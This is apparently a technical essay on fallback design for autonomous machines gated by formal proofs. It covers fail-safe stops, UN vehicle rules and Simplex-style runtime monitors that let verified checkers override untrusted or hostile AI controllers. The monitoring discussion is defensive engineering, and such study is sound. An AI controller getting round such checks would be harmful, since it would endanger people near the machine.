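Besides being fail-safe or fail-operational, a component can be fail-silent, meaning that it delivers either a correct output or none, and a system can be fail-degraded, meaning that it continues at a lower level of performance. A checker should be fail-silent, because its silence then amounts to a refusal. The van as a whole should not be fail-silent, because it would leave the road if its controls stopped producing output on a bend. Designers often build fail-operational machines from fail-silent parts, because when one controller stops producing output, the other can take over without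 any need to determine which one is correct.

### The procedure applied to nine machines

| Machine | Fallback when proofs stop | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Press | Passive stop: springs release the clutch and apply the brake | The ram has to stop before a hand gets under it, and can then rest for days |
| Lift | Passive stop, then a slow move to the nearest floor on battery power | The brake holds the car indefinitely, but the people inside need to get out |
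| Train | Passive stop by air brakes, then parking brakes; if on fire in a tunnel, drive out first | Signals protect a standing train, but smoke in a tunnel can kill the passengers |
| Road vehicle | Manoeuvre to a shoulder or parking place; stop in lane if it cannot see or steer | A standing vehicle may be hit, and blocks others |
| Multirotor drone | Controlled landing on a spot chosen beforehand | It falls if its motors stop, and its battery lasts minutes |
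| Fixed-wing aircraft | Continued flight in a holding pattern, then a landing | It needs airspeed to stay up |
| Walking robot | Controlled stop: crouch or sit, then power off | It falls over without power |
| Chemical reactor | Feed valves spring shut, cooling valves spring open, stirrer runs on a backup supply | The reaction goes on producing heat after the feed stops |
| Ventilator | Continued operation at the last accepted settings, with an alarm | Lack of oxygen damages the brain within minutes |

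The press is less simple than it looks, because some older presses have a clutch that cannot disengage during a stroke. Once the ram starts down, it completes the stroke regardless of the gate's output. The answer to the second question is therefore no, and the gate has to obtain a proof for the whole stroke before the stroke begins.

For the drone, a passive stop means falling. With dead motors, it would fall from 60 metres in about three and a half seconds and hit the ground at roughly 120 km/h (ignoring air resistance). A descent at 3 metres per second would take 20 seconds and need power, attitude control and somewhere clear to land. A parachute can be the last resort because it needs little more than a spring and a trigger, but nobody can choose where the drone lands.

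For a fixed-wing aircraft, the fallback can be a vigorous manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 fighter whose student pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. No proof checker was involved. The recovery prevented only the immediate crash, and if the pilot had not regained consciousness, the aircraft would have needed a further plan before its fuel ran out. A drone has no pilot on board to take over, so it needs that further plan from the start.

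The ventilator's fallback also has limits, because the last accepted settings may no longer suit the patient. The machine therefore needs a battery, an alarm that quickly brings staff who can take over with a hand-squeezed bag, and a valve that opens to the room if everything else fails. The valve is a passive fallback, but it helps only patients who can breathe a little, by keeping them from breathing against a closed tube.

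### What the rules require in late 2026

For road vehicles, the engineering society SAE International introduced the term "minimal risk condition" in its standard J3016. It means a stable, stopped condition. A driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to it to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. At level 4 of SAE's scale and above, the system must reach this condition by itself. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* notes that its form depends on where the vehicle is and what went wrong. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged front lidar might stop immediately.

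The definition is less demanding than that of a safe state. It requires the vehicle to have stopped and the risk of a crash to be lower than before, but it doesn't specify a level of risk or a duration, so a taxi stopped on a level crossing could arguably meet it.

The most detailed binding rules are in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers automated lane-keeping on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, with a driver in the seat. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The current series of amendments, from January 2023, sets out the following sequence:

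1. The system asks the driver to take over, and makes the warning more insistent within 4 seconds.
2. If the driver does not respond, a "minimum risk manoeuvre" begins, at the earliest 10 seconds after the request. After a severe failure it may begin immediately.
3. The vehicle brakes with its hazard lights on, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It stops wherever the risk is lowest under the circumstances. If it cannot change lanes, it stops in its own lane.
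4. The system then switches off, and the vehicle may not move again without manual input.

After the system determines that it cannot continue, a car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres during the ten-second warning and another 163 metres while braking, which takes 19 seconds in total. A gate that checks ten commands a second would have to approve 190 commands in that time or rely on a plan it had already accepted. The rule against moving off again would have kept the Cruise car where it was if its first stop had counted as the end of a manoeuvre. But the rule depends on a driver being able to move the car later, and an empty van has no driver.

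The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two versions because UN vehicle law rests on two treaties. The first version, UN Regulation 185, cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027. Under a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The second version is a global technical regulation, which takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, including in the United States (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

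GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment to the global text that has manufacturers describe how their system responds to failures, whether by fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems or the removal of functions. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a proposal that would require a vehicle to bring itself to a stop, rather than just deactivate its system, when a person has too little time to take over. Both texts treat the fallback as something to specify in advance, though neither mentions proofs.

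The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive, which still applies in late 2026, requires that a loss of power must not let a workpiece fall from the machine. This already rules out the electromagnetic gripper over the technician unless it has a backup supply. A new Machinery Regulation is due to replace the directive on 20 January 2027 and extends the requirement to the loss of a network connection. That is probably the closest the law comes to covering a machine that connects to its prover by radio. In the United States, the electrical standard NFPA 79 uses the same stop categories as IEC 60204-1, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was revised in 2025, but the one for walking robots is still a draft.

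### The dispute over stopping in the lane

UN Regulation 157 originally covered only driving in a single lane at up to 60 km/h, so a vehicle whose driver did not respond stopped in its lane. Even before the regulation was adopted, the carmakers' international body, OICA, had argued that vehicles should be able to change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, and the UK supported this, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs. The regulation now permits speeds up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes to reach a stopping place. The drafters evidently thought that a vehicle on a fast road should have a better option than stopping in its lane, though the regulation still lists the vehicle's own lane among the possible stopping areas.

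The new rules for driverless vehicles also leave this choice open. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* explains that the requirements set out when a vehicle must bring itself to a stop, but not how or where. Its examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. This flexibility is defensible because a vehicle with failing sensors may be more dangerous changing lanes than standing still, and no single end state would suit both a motorway lorry and a campus shuttle.

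On the other hand, a permissive rule makes it hard to tell a good stop from a bad one. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper on what manufacturers must report, observes that the reporting text does not require a report when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place, and does not define an unsafe place. The paper does not argue that all in-lane stops are unacceptable. But if nobody has to report the bad ones, regulators will struggle to learn how common they are. In 2023 San Francisco's fire chief publicly objected to driverless cars that stopped in the way of her crews.

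Much of the disagreement comes down to a comparison. Let λ₁ be the rate at which other vehicles hit one that is standing in the lane, λ₂ the rate for one on the shoulder, *T* the time until somebody removes it, and *m* the probability of a collision on the way to the shoulder. If the collisions are about equally severe, and the probabilities small, moving over is better when

*m* < (λ₁ − λ₂) · *T*

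Suppose, with invented figures, that a standing vehicle is struck once in 500 hours in the lane and once in 10,000 hours on the shoulder. For a wait of one hour, moving over is better if the manoeuvre carries less than a 0.19% chance of a collision. A vehicle with working sensors should manage that, and one with no view to the rear may not. On a quiet street with a recovery crew five minutes away, the threshold is far lower and stopping in the lane may well be right. (The formula leaves out the ambulance stuck behind the van, which counts further against the lane.)

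A proof gate could copy how Regulation 157 handles the view to the rear. If the system detects no vehicle approaching in the lane it is about to enter, it must assume that one is there, at the edge of its sensor range. For an ordinary traffic lane, it must also assume that this vehicle is travelling at up to 30 km/h above the speed limit. If the statement to be proved included these assumptions, the gate would allow the lane change only if the sensor range was long enough.

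A missing proof is a poor reason to stop in the lane, because the vehicle can usually still sense its surroundings, steer and brake. Stopping there is defensible when the vehicle has lost one of those abilities or when a person may be underneath it. If a van blocks a motorway because its prover took too long, its fallback is badly designed, even if it satisfies the definition in J3016.

### What each choice costs

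| Fallback | What must work after the failure | What the owner pays |
|---|---|---|
| Passive stop | Springs, friction, gravity | The task, the restart, and wear from abrupt stops |
| Controlled stop | Motors and a timer for a second or so | The task, the restart, and a little stored energy |
| Manoeuvre to a safe place | Sensing, steering and power for seconds to minutes | Backup equipment, an energy reserve, and a wider margin in normal use |
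| Continued operation | The whole essential function until someone takes over | Duplicate sensing, power and actuation, and a second assured controller |

The losses from giving up the task add up when it happens often. If the arm over the bench stops for five minutes twenty times in a 16-hour day, the factory loses about a tenth of its output, and somebody will soon want to bypass the gate.

Fail-operational design avoids those losses but is expensive, and duplicating a controller improves reliability less than it appears to. Suppose a controller fails once in 10,000 hours. The probability that two independent controllers both fail in the same hour is one in a hundred million. If just 2% of failures have a shared cause, such as a software bug or an overheated cabinet, the probability rises 200-fold, to about two in a million. Hobbs and colleagues note that commercial aviation has to show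 that its safety constraints hold for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Adding copies of the same controller will not meet that standard, however many there are. The controllers have to differ in design and have separate power and wiring, which adds weight and requires another round of development. Some designs include a third controller so that a vote can settle disagreements.

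One way to save money is to make the second controller much simpler than the first. In the Simplex architecture, a monitor watches an untrusted high-performance controller and switches to a simple, well-understood one before the machine reaches a state from which the simple one cannot recover. *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, by Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), notes that two separate computers can exceed the size, weight and power available in a small vehicle. They put both controllers on one chip, with software that keeps them apart, and tested the design on a small rover and an inverted pendulum. The pendulum is a useful test because, like a walking robot, it falls over if its backup controller merely stops. The design protects against a misbehaving neural network but not against a chip failure, since both controllers run on the same chip.

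The plain controller still has to be trustworthy, so the work of assurance falls there. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour guarding AI components with simpler systems that engineers can fully understand, and regard guaranteed safe AI as speculative. They also distinguish tolerating a fault, so that it never becomes a failure, from managing a failure so that it is safe, as when a broken-down train comes to a halt. Failure management suits systems in which some failures are acceptable, but it does not directly suit systems that are too important to fail, such as a ventilator on which a patient depends.

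A proof-gated device can use a second prover of a different design, and a valid proof from either is enough. The second prover needs no assurance, so adding it is far cheaper than adding a second checker or a second set of brakes. It helps when one prover crashes or gets stuck, but less when the statement is so hard that both run out of time.

A reduced mode can make the statement easier to prove. At 20 km/h and the gentle braking rate, the van stops in 4 metres instead of 24, and it can reach far fewer places in the next tenth of a second, so the prover has less to rule out. If its sensors and brakes still work, the van needs no duplicate equipment for this and may still finish its delivery. On a motorway, however, a van at 20 km/h is nearly as much of an obstacle as a stationary one, so the van can use the reduced mode there only to reach the next exit or the shoulder.

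## Proving the fallback before each action

A machine can be within all its limits and already be unable to stop in time, so a gate has to make sure of the fallback before every command:

1. Accept a new command only if it comes with a complete plan that starts with that command, and with a proof that the plan is permanently safe. This means that the device stays within its safety limits throughout the plan and forever afterwards.
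2. Store the accepted plan in place of the old one.
3. If the next proof is missing, late or wrong, run the rest of the stored plan.

The certificate has to contain the safe plan itself, because a proof that only shows such a plan exists would leave the device with nothing to run.

### A van approaching a stationary lorry

On a faster road, the van is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a lorry standing in its lane. The van can brake at 6 m/s², so its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*) = 400/12 = 33.3 metres. It gets a new command every 0.1 seconds and covers 2 metres between commands.

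The main controller proposes to cruise for one more step. The attached plan is to cruise for 0.1 seconds, brake to a standstill, then hold the brakes on. This needs 2 + 33.3 = 35.3 metres of free road.

With 37 metres free, the gate accepts the proof. The van cruises and keeps the rest of the plan (brake, then hold) in memory. A tenth of a second later it has 35 metres free, and the controller proposes cruising again. Cruising for another tenth of a second and then braking would take 35.3 metres, so no valid proof exists and the gate refuses. The van runs its stored plan and stops after 33.3 metres, 1.7 metres short of the lorry. It would have stopped in the same place if the prover had crashed, because the checker had already accepted the stored plan.

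The refusal still leaves the main controller some choice. At 35 metres it could have proposed braking at 4 m/s² for the next step. The van would cover 1.98 metres, slow to 19.6 m/s and need another 32.0 metres to stop. The total is 34.0 metres, so the gate would have accepted the proposal.

Now suppose that each proof shows only that the van will not hit anything in the next 0.1 seconds. The gate accepts a correct proof for cruising at 37 metres from the lorry, at 35, at 33 and so on down to 3. At 1 metre, the gate blocks cruising and the van brakes fully, but it still hits the lorry at 19.7 m/s.

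A longer look-ahead does not solve this if it ends while the van is still moving. If the proof covers one second of the plan, the van keeps cruising until it has 17 metres left, and hits the lorry at 14 m/s (50 km/h). The proof has to cover the whole plan, which ends 3.4 seconds ahead, and what happens after that. "Hold the brakes on" is a good last command because it works on level ground and on hills, whereas "zero torque" is safe only on level ground.

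### From Simplex to plans checked on the spot

This idea underlies the Simplex architecture, which Nesti and colleagues trace to a 1994 proposal for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems without endangering them. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out the general principle in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

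*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program and have a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but prevent it from adding, changing or deleting items, and they set a timer. If the fast program finishes in time and a quick check finds the list in order, they use the result. Otherwise the slow program sorts the list.

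A van cannot take back a bad steering command, and it may be impossible to tell in advance whether a command is correct. Sha's monitor instead predicts the state the command would lead to, and rejects the command if the simple controller might be unable to recover from that state. His example is the Boeing 777, which has its own sophisticated flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. While the sophisticated controller is in control, the aircraft should stay within the range of flight that the secondary one can handle.

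*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) notes that in the classic Simplex architecture, engineers certify the backup controller and the monitor, or decision module, in advance. They therefore have to know the region within which the backup controller can keep the machine safe.

That region is hard to find. Nesti and colleagues could calculate it for their pendulum with standard stability theory, which may underestimate the region but never overestimates it. For their rover, they had no equations that covered all the unsafe situations, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles.

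*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which the backup controller doesn't have to be verified in advance. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) The backup controller can be a neural network, and it can be wrong. At every step it proposes a plan, and the decision module checks that plan from the machine's current state. This is usually easier than advance verification, which has to cover every situation the machine might meet. In a revised version of its programme thesis, ARIA likewise says that checking at run time is particularly useful when covering all the cases beforehand would take exponential computation.

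Mehmood and colleagues' decision module does the safety calculation itself, whereas in a proof-gated device the prover does it and the checker only verifies the result. The backup controller then needs no more trust than the prover, but people still have to trust the memory that holds the plan and whatever carries it out.

### Why the device stays safe

Let *x* be the state of the device, *u* a command, and *w* a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, that can take any value in a fixed set *W*. The model gives the next state as *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*). A state is admissible if it satisfies all the safety limits.

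The device stores a plan *s*, which is a list of commands. Two functions act on it. When a new plan *t* comes in,

update(*x*, *s*, *t*) = *t* if the checker accepts a proof that *t* is permanently safe from *x*, and *s* otherwise.

The other function takes the next command off the list:

step(*s*) = (first command of *s*, the rest of *s*).

If only one command is left, step returns it and keeps it in the list, so the device repeats its last command for as long as necessary. One cycle then runs as follows:

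1. The main controller proposes a command *u*.
2. The backup controller extends *u* into a plan *t* that begins with *u*, and the prover looks for a proof.
3. The device replaces *s* with update(*x*, *s*, *t*).
4. It applies step, sends the first command to the actuators, and keeps the rest as its new *s*.
5. The state changes to *f*(*x*, command, *w*).

A plan is permanently safe from state *x* if, when the device runs it from *x* and then repeats the last command forever, every state along the way is admissible, whatever disturbances occur. A command is recoverable if, whatever the disturbance, it leads to a state from which a permanently safe plan exists.

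When disturbances are possible, a single plan has to work for all of them. Suppose a gust may push the van left or right during the next step. A fixed command such as "steer right" corrects only one of these pushes, and the device has to store its plan before it knows which is coming. The plan can still respond to the gust if its entries are rules such as "steer towards the middle of the lane", but the device then needs working sensors to follow it.

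The safety theorem states that if the device starts with a plan that is permanently safe from its initial state, and the checker accepts only permanently safe plans, then every state the device passes through is admissible, whatever the two controllers do. The proof shows by induction that the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state at the start of each cycle.

The claim holds at the start by assumption. Suppose it holds at the start of some cycle. The function update returns either the old plan, which is permanently safe by supposition, or a new plan that the checker has accepted, which is permanently safe because the checker is correct. The device then carries out the first command of the returned plan. By the definition of permanently safe, the next state is admissible for every disturbance in *W*. The rest of the plan is permanently safe from that state, since running the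 whole plan is the same as running its first command and then the rest. So the claim holds at the start of the next cycle and, by induction, at every cycle.

The argument does not depend on any facts about the controllers or the prover, so it holds even if all of them are broken or hostile. A missing, late or rejected proof leaves the old plan in place, so the device can act without working out which of these happened.

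ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) adopts this scheme in a footnote as one way to build a certifiable AI controller. If certification fails or runs out of time, the system switches to the backup controller, which was proven able to recover at the previous step. ARIA notes that an inductive proof can certify such a system. But the footnote requires only that the backup be "very likely" to succeed, so the bound on failure grows with each command. If each of the van's 36,000 commands an hour may leave it unrecoverable with probability δ, the bound is 36,000 δ per hour. To match commercial aviation's one in a billion, δ has to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per command. The true risk may be far lower than the bound, but the proof would not establish that.

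ARIA's revised thesis gives the backup a larger role. It proposes training a backup policy that sacrifices some performance for guarantees that are stronger and hold in a wider variety of situations. In May 2026, however, ARIA announced that it was moving the £18 million earmarked for fine-tuning AI models into tools for modelling and proof, so a working demonstration from that programme now looks less likely.

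### Why safety alone is not enough

A checker that rejects everything also satisfies the safety theorem. If the van's initial plan is to stay parked, this checker will keep it parked forever, so it will never hit anything.

Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the transparency theorem, which gives conditions under which the gate never interferes:

- The main controller proposes only recoverable commands.
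- The backup controller finds a permanently safe plan beginning with the proposed command whenever there is one.
- The decision module accepts every permanently safe plan.

Because the main controller's proposed command is recoverable, at least one permanently safe plan begins with it. The backup controller finds one such plan, and the module accepts it. `step` then sends the actuators the plan's first command, which is the one the main controller proposed.

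No proof-gated device will fully meet the last condition, because the prover would have to find a proof for every permanently safe plan before the deadline, and no program can do that for a rich enough logic. The theorem is still useful for diagnosis because it narrows the causes of a refusal to three: an unrecoverable command, a poor backup plan, or a good plan without an accepted proof. Only an unrecoverable command calls for a change to the main controller.

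Each isolated false refusal would make the van brake hard for a tenth of a second and slow it by 0.6 m/s. The main controller would regain control when the next proof was accepted. One jolt a month would hardly matter, but one a minute would make the van unpleasant to ride in and increase the risk of it being hit from behind.

### What the simulations found

Mehmood and colleagues tested the architecture in a simulation of twelve robots moving across a flat surface. The robots started on a circle of radius 10 (no units given) and headed for the opposite side, so their direct paths all met in the middle. The main controller steered them towards their targets, and the backup controller steered them outwards. Both controllers relied on numerical optimisation, and the researchers could make them unsafe by stopping the optimisation early.

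The decision module rejected the proposed plan 10 times. All twelve robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724; the minimum allowed distance was 1.7. In a separate run with seven robots, the backup controller itself produced a bad plan, in which two robots' paths crossed. The module rejected it, and the robots avoided each other by following the plan stored one step earlier. A classic Simplex design would have relied on that backup controller.

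The test for permanent safety in this experiment seems to have a gap. A plan passed if the robots stayed far enough apart while it ran, and if the straight lines ahead of them did not cross at the end, after which they would keep a constant velocity. But two robots can approach each other on parallel lines that are 1 unit apart. The lines never cross, yet the robots pass at a distance of 1, well below the limit of 1.7. It probably made no difference here, because the backup controller was sending the robots outwards. A sound test for each pair would be

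(*p*₁ − *p*₂) · (*v*₁ − *v*₂) ≥ 0,

where *p* stands for position and *v* for velocity. This means that the distance between them is not shrinking, and at constant velocity it will then never shrink. A gate that demanded a formal proof would have exposed the gap, because "their lines do not cross, so they stay 1.7 apart" is false and has no proof.

The other experiment used a detailed model of the F-16 fighter. Groups of aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second, and the program chose new manoeuvres every two seconds. The backup controller was a set of neural networks that compress the lookup table of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Nobody had proved the networks safe for groups of aircraft.

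| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex (limit 1,500 ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Unsafe (two aircraft collide) | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500 feet that counts as a near collision. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex let them fly much closer to their intended courses.

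The checks were fast enough for the robots, which made a decision every 0.3 seconds. Calculating all the states that seven robots might reach over 12 steps took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop, when every position and velocity could be off by up to 0.02 at each step. But the robots follow linear equations, for which such calculations take little compute.

The F-16 equations are nonlinear, and the researchers checked those plans by simulating them without disturbances. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each in the two seconds between decisions, and the aircraft start almost a minute's flight from the centre. Parallel processors or faster code could probably close that gap.

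In both experiments, one decision module commanded every robot or aircraft, unlike in real traffic. The results are good evidence that two unreliable controllers can make a safe system, as the theorem predicts, but they provide no evidence of how often a prover would find its proofs in time.

### Other methods that keep a way out

Several groups have developed similar methods. Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues, for example, developed fail-safe trajectory planning for cars, and in 2020 they published a version that runs formal verification on board. The car plans its normal route based on what other road users will most likely do. It also keeps an emergency manoeuvre that avoids everywhere they could legally reach. It follows the normal route only up to the point where a verified emergency manoeuvre branches off.

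Model predictive control is a method that plans a number of steps ahead by optimisation, carries out the first, and then plans again. Engineers can make it safe with a terminal safe set, a set of states that the machine can stay in forever. If *A* is the set of admissible states, the set *X* qualifies if

*X* lies within *A*, and for every *x* in *X* some command *u* keeps *f*(*x*, *u*, *w*) in *X* for all *w*.

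Every plan must end in *X*. If the optimiser finds no solution at the next step, the machine runs the rest of the old plan and then stays in *X*. For the van, *X* might be "stationary, brakes on", and for an aircraft it might be a holding circle. The induction is the same as before, with the set *X* replacing the repeated last command. Mehmood and colleagues object that the method works only with this type of controller, and that the version they discuss does not formalise when the machine may leave the stored plan.

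The gatekeeper method, introduced by Devansh Agrawal and colleagues, lets the main controller run for as long as it safely can. (It is separate from ARIA's gatekeeper.) *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper* (2025) points out that a planned route may avoid every obstacle and still end somewhere with no safe continuation. The method therefore assumes a known backup set, in which a backup controller keeps the machine safe, instead of computing the larger set of all states from which the machine can stay safe. The backup set may change over time, so it can include places that are safe only for a while, such as a hard shoulder that opens to traffic at rush hour.

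*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares gatekeeper with model predictive shielding. Both test a trajectory that follows the main controller for a time *T*, then the backup controller. Shielding fixes *T* in advance, while gatekeeper tries the longest *T* it allows, then shorter ones until a trajectory passes. Gatekeeper can also test the candidates in parallel.

Suppose the van has 60 metres free. It can cruise for 26 metres and still have 34 left to stop, so gatekeeper would set *T* to 1.3 seconds. If the next few proofs failed, the van would keep cruising and could pick up a new plan before it had to brake. With *T* fixed at one step, it would brake after 0.1 seconds despite having plenty of room. A proof-gated device could get the same benefit if the backup controller attached plans that cruise for longer. The proofs might be harder to find, since they would have to cover more seconds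 of other people's movements.

| Method | What engineers verify in advance | What happens at run time | Response when the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The backup controller and the region from which it can recover | A monitor tests whether the next state stays in the region | The backup controller takes over |
| Black-Box Simplex | The decision module | The module checks a new backup plan at every step | The device runs its stored plan |
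| Fail-safe trajectory planning | The prediction and checking method | The car checks an emergency manoeuvre against all lawful traffic | The car runs its last verified manoeuvre |
| Predictive control with a terminal set | The terminal set | An optimiser looks for a plan that ends in the set | The machine runs the rest of its old plan |
| gatekeeper | The backup set and its controller | A search finds how long the main controller can safely continue | The backup controller takes over when that time runs out |

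Other methods alter the command. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that change a dangerous command as little as possible, so the van might turn slightly less sharply than its controller commanded. This is smoother than refusing the command. However, the filter usually has to solve an optimisation problem at each step, and Mehmood and colleagues warn that the problem may sometimes have no solution. In a proof-gated device, the filter can sit on the untrusted side, before the prover. It can then improve the commands, and if it fails, the device can still use the stored plan.

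Researchers have not agreed on whether to check backup plans at run time. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose a Simplex layer with a safe controller that engineers have verified beforehand, as in the classic design. Their paper is a research agenda and reports no tests of that layer. A backup verified beforehand is better for machines simple enough to have one, since it needs no new plan at each step. Run-time plans seem more practical for a van in traffic, where the right way to stop changes from second to second.

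### Assumptions behind the guarantee

The induction needs a safe plan to start from. A parked van has one, and the simulated F-16s started with a plan to fly in clockwise circles forever. A gate that takes over mid-drive may have none. If a human driver hands over the van at 20 m/s with 30 metres of free road, braking can only slow it to 6.3 m/s before it hits the lorry. So the gate should take control only once it has accepted a plan, and warn the driver if it cannot find one. The same condition applies whenever the main controller takes over again from a person.

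The model also has to be accurate. Suppose the road is wet and the van can brake at only 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is then 40 metres, and under the plan that the gate accepted with 37 metres free, it hits the lorry at 7.1 m/s (25 km/h). Engineers can allow for this by making the proof cover every braking rate from 5 to 6 m/s². The gate then blocks the van from cruising with less than 42 metres free. But ice might reduce braking to 1 m/s², and a proof that always allowed for ice would require 202 metres. The range therefore has to depend on the weather and on what the sensors detect, and the proof then relies on those too.

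Errors in the part of the model that covers the fallback are especially hard to notice. The van cruises all day, producing thousands of observations that confirm its model of cruising, but it may go weeks without braking hard. Worn brake pads may go unnoticed until the van needs the fallback. A short brake test at the start of each trip would supply some of the missing data.

A device can also monitor its model by comparing each new reading with the range of states that the last proof predicted. If a reading falls outside that range, the proof no longer covers the stored plan. The device may still have nothing better to run, but it can slow down or warn someone while it still has some safety margin. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extends Simplex in this direction by switching to a robust backup controller when a monitor detects too much uncertainty, as well as when the machine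 nears the edge of its safe region. It can handle some physical failures as well as software ones. Zheng and colleagues want perception software to report "unknown" when its output is uncertain, so that later stages do not treat a guess as a fact. That would have helped the Cruise car, which lost track of the pedestrian underneath it.

Disturbances must stay within the set *W*, and for a vehicle *W* includes the behaviour of other people. If *W* includes a pedestrian stepping out from behind any parked car at any moment, a van at 50 km/h on an ordinary street has no permanently safe plan, and the gate will never let it reach that speed. If *W* excludes this entirely, the proofs are easy but worthless. Pek and Althoff's restriction to lawful behaviour is a reasonable compromise because it gives a definite boundary and makes the car responsible for its own conduct, although it provides no guarantee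 for a child who runs into the road.

A stationary van has the same problem. Another driver can run into it, so strictly speaking it is not permanently safe in any traffic lane. The designer has to weaken the condition, for example to "the van does not drive into anything", and deal separately with the risk of being hit. If that risk is left out, the proof would certify a stop in the fast lane as safe forever.

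A proof that a fallback stays safe forever also has to account for the battery. If the model leaves out energy, "hover here" will pass as a drone's last command even though the battery will run out. Phan and colleagues include energy in their model of a ground rover, which turns back to the last power station it visited when its battery falls to a threshold. They calculate the threshold from a guarantee that the return trip uses no more energy than the trip out, and they prove that the rover never runs out of power.

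The rover's guarantee holds only if two components switch to their backups together. The part that chooses destinations sends the rover back to the power station, but only the backup version of the navigation part stays within the energy budget. If the main controller keeps navigating, the rover may run out of power on the way. In the van, a plan to brake while following the lane fails in a similar way if the stored plan controls the brakes but the main controller still controls the steering. One trigger should therefore start the whole plan.

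Some hardware must still be able to run the fallback plan if the checker fails. In Black-Box Simplex, the decision module both checks new plans and carries out the stored one, and the safety theorem assumes that the module never stops. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a time limit for each calculation and separate hardware for the two controllers. These measures protect the module from controller crashes, but would not keep the plan running if the module itself crashed. Nesti and colleagues' design puts sensing, actuation and the backup controller on a single chip, so a chip failure would stop all three.

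A proof-gated device can avoid this weakness by putting update and step on separate hardware. The checker sends each accepted plan to a small controller that sits beside the brakes and steering and has its own clock and power supply. If no new plan arrives by the next step, the controller runs the plan it already has. The controller needs room for two plans, so that if the checker fails halfway through sending a new one, the old one is still complete.

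What else has to keep working depends on the kind of plan. A fixed list of commands needs only a clock and working actuators, but it cannot correct errors. If the van is pointing one degree off course when it starts to brake, it will be 0.6 metres off line when it stops. That is acceptable in the middle of a wide lane but could be fatal beside a cyclist. A plan that steers by the lane markings corrects the error, but it needs the camera and the software that finds the markings to keep working without the checker.

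## Setting deadlines for late and expiring proofs

A stored plan gives the device something to do when a proof fails to arrive, but the designer still has to decide how long the device may wait before it starts braking. A short deadline makes the van brake whenever the prover is a little slow, but with a long one the van may get too close to the lorry to stop. If the prover needs more time than the van can safely wait, the van has to drive more slowly.

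### How long the device can wait

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, calls the longest tolerable delay the fault-tolerant time interval. It is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism steps in. The time to detect the fault, *D*, plus the time to react to it, *R*, has to be shorter than this interval, *F*:

*D* + *R* < *F*

For a machine that has to avoid a collision, it is better to end the interval at the last moment when the fallback still works, and to count the reaction only until the brakes take hold. Suppose the van is travelling at 20 m/s with 50 metres of free road ahead when proofs stop arriving. It needs 33.3 metres to stop, so the interval ends after 16.7 metres, or 0.83 seconds. If the interval ended at the collision and the reaction ended when the van had stopped, the inequality could not hold, because the van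 would hit the lorry after 2.5 seconds without braking and takes 3.3 seconds to stop. Yet the van can stop in time, because braking also delays its arrival at the lorry.

Brakes take a moment to build up pressure. If that takes 0.15 seconds, the van has 0.68 seconds left in which to detect the fault, or six whole control steps. In general,

*D* < (*d* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v* − *R*

where *d* is the free distance, *v* the speed and *a* the braking rate. (At 20 m/s, the brake lag adds 3 metres to every stopping distance that follows.)

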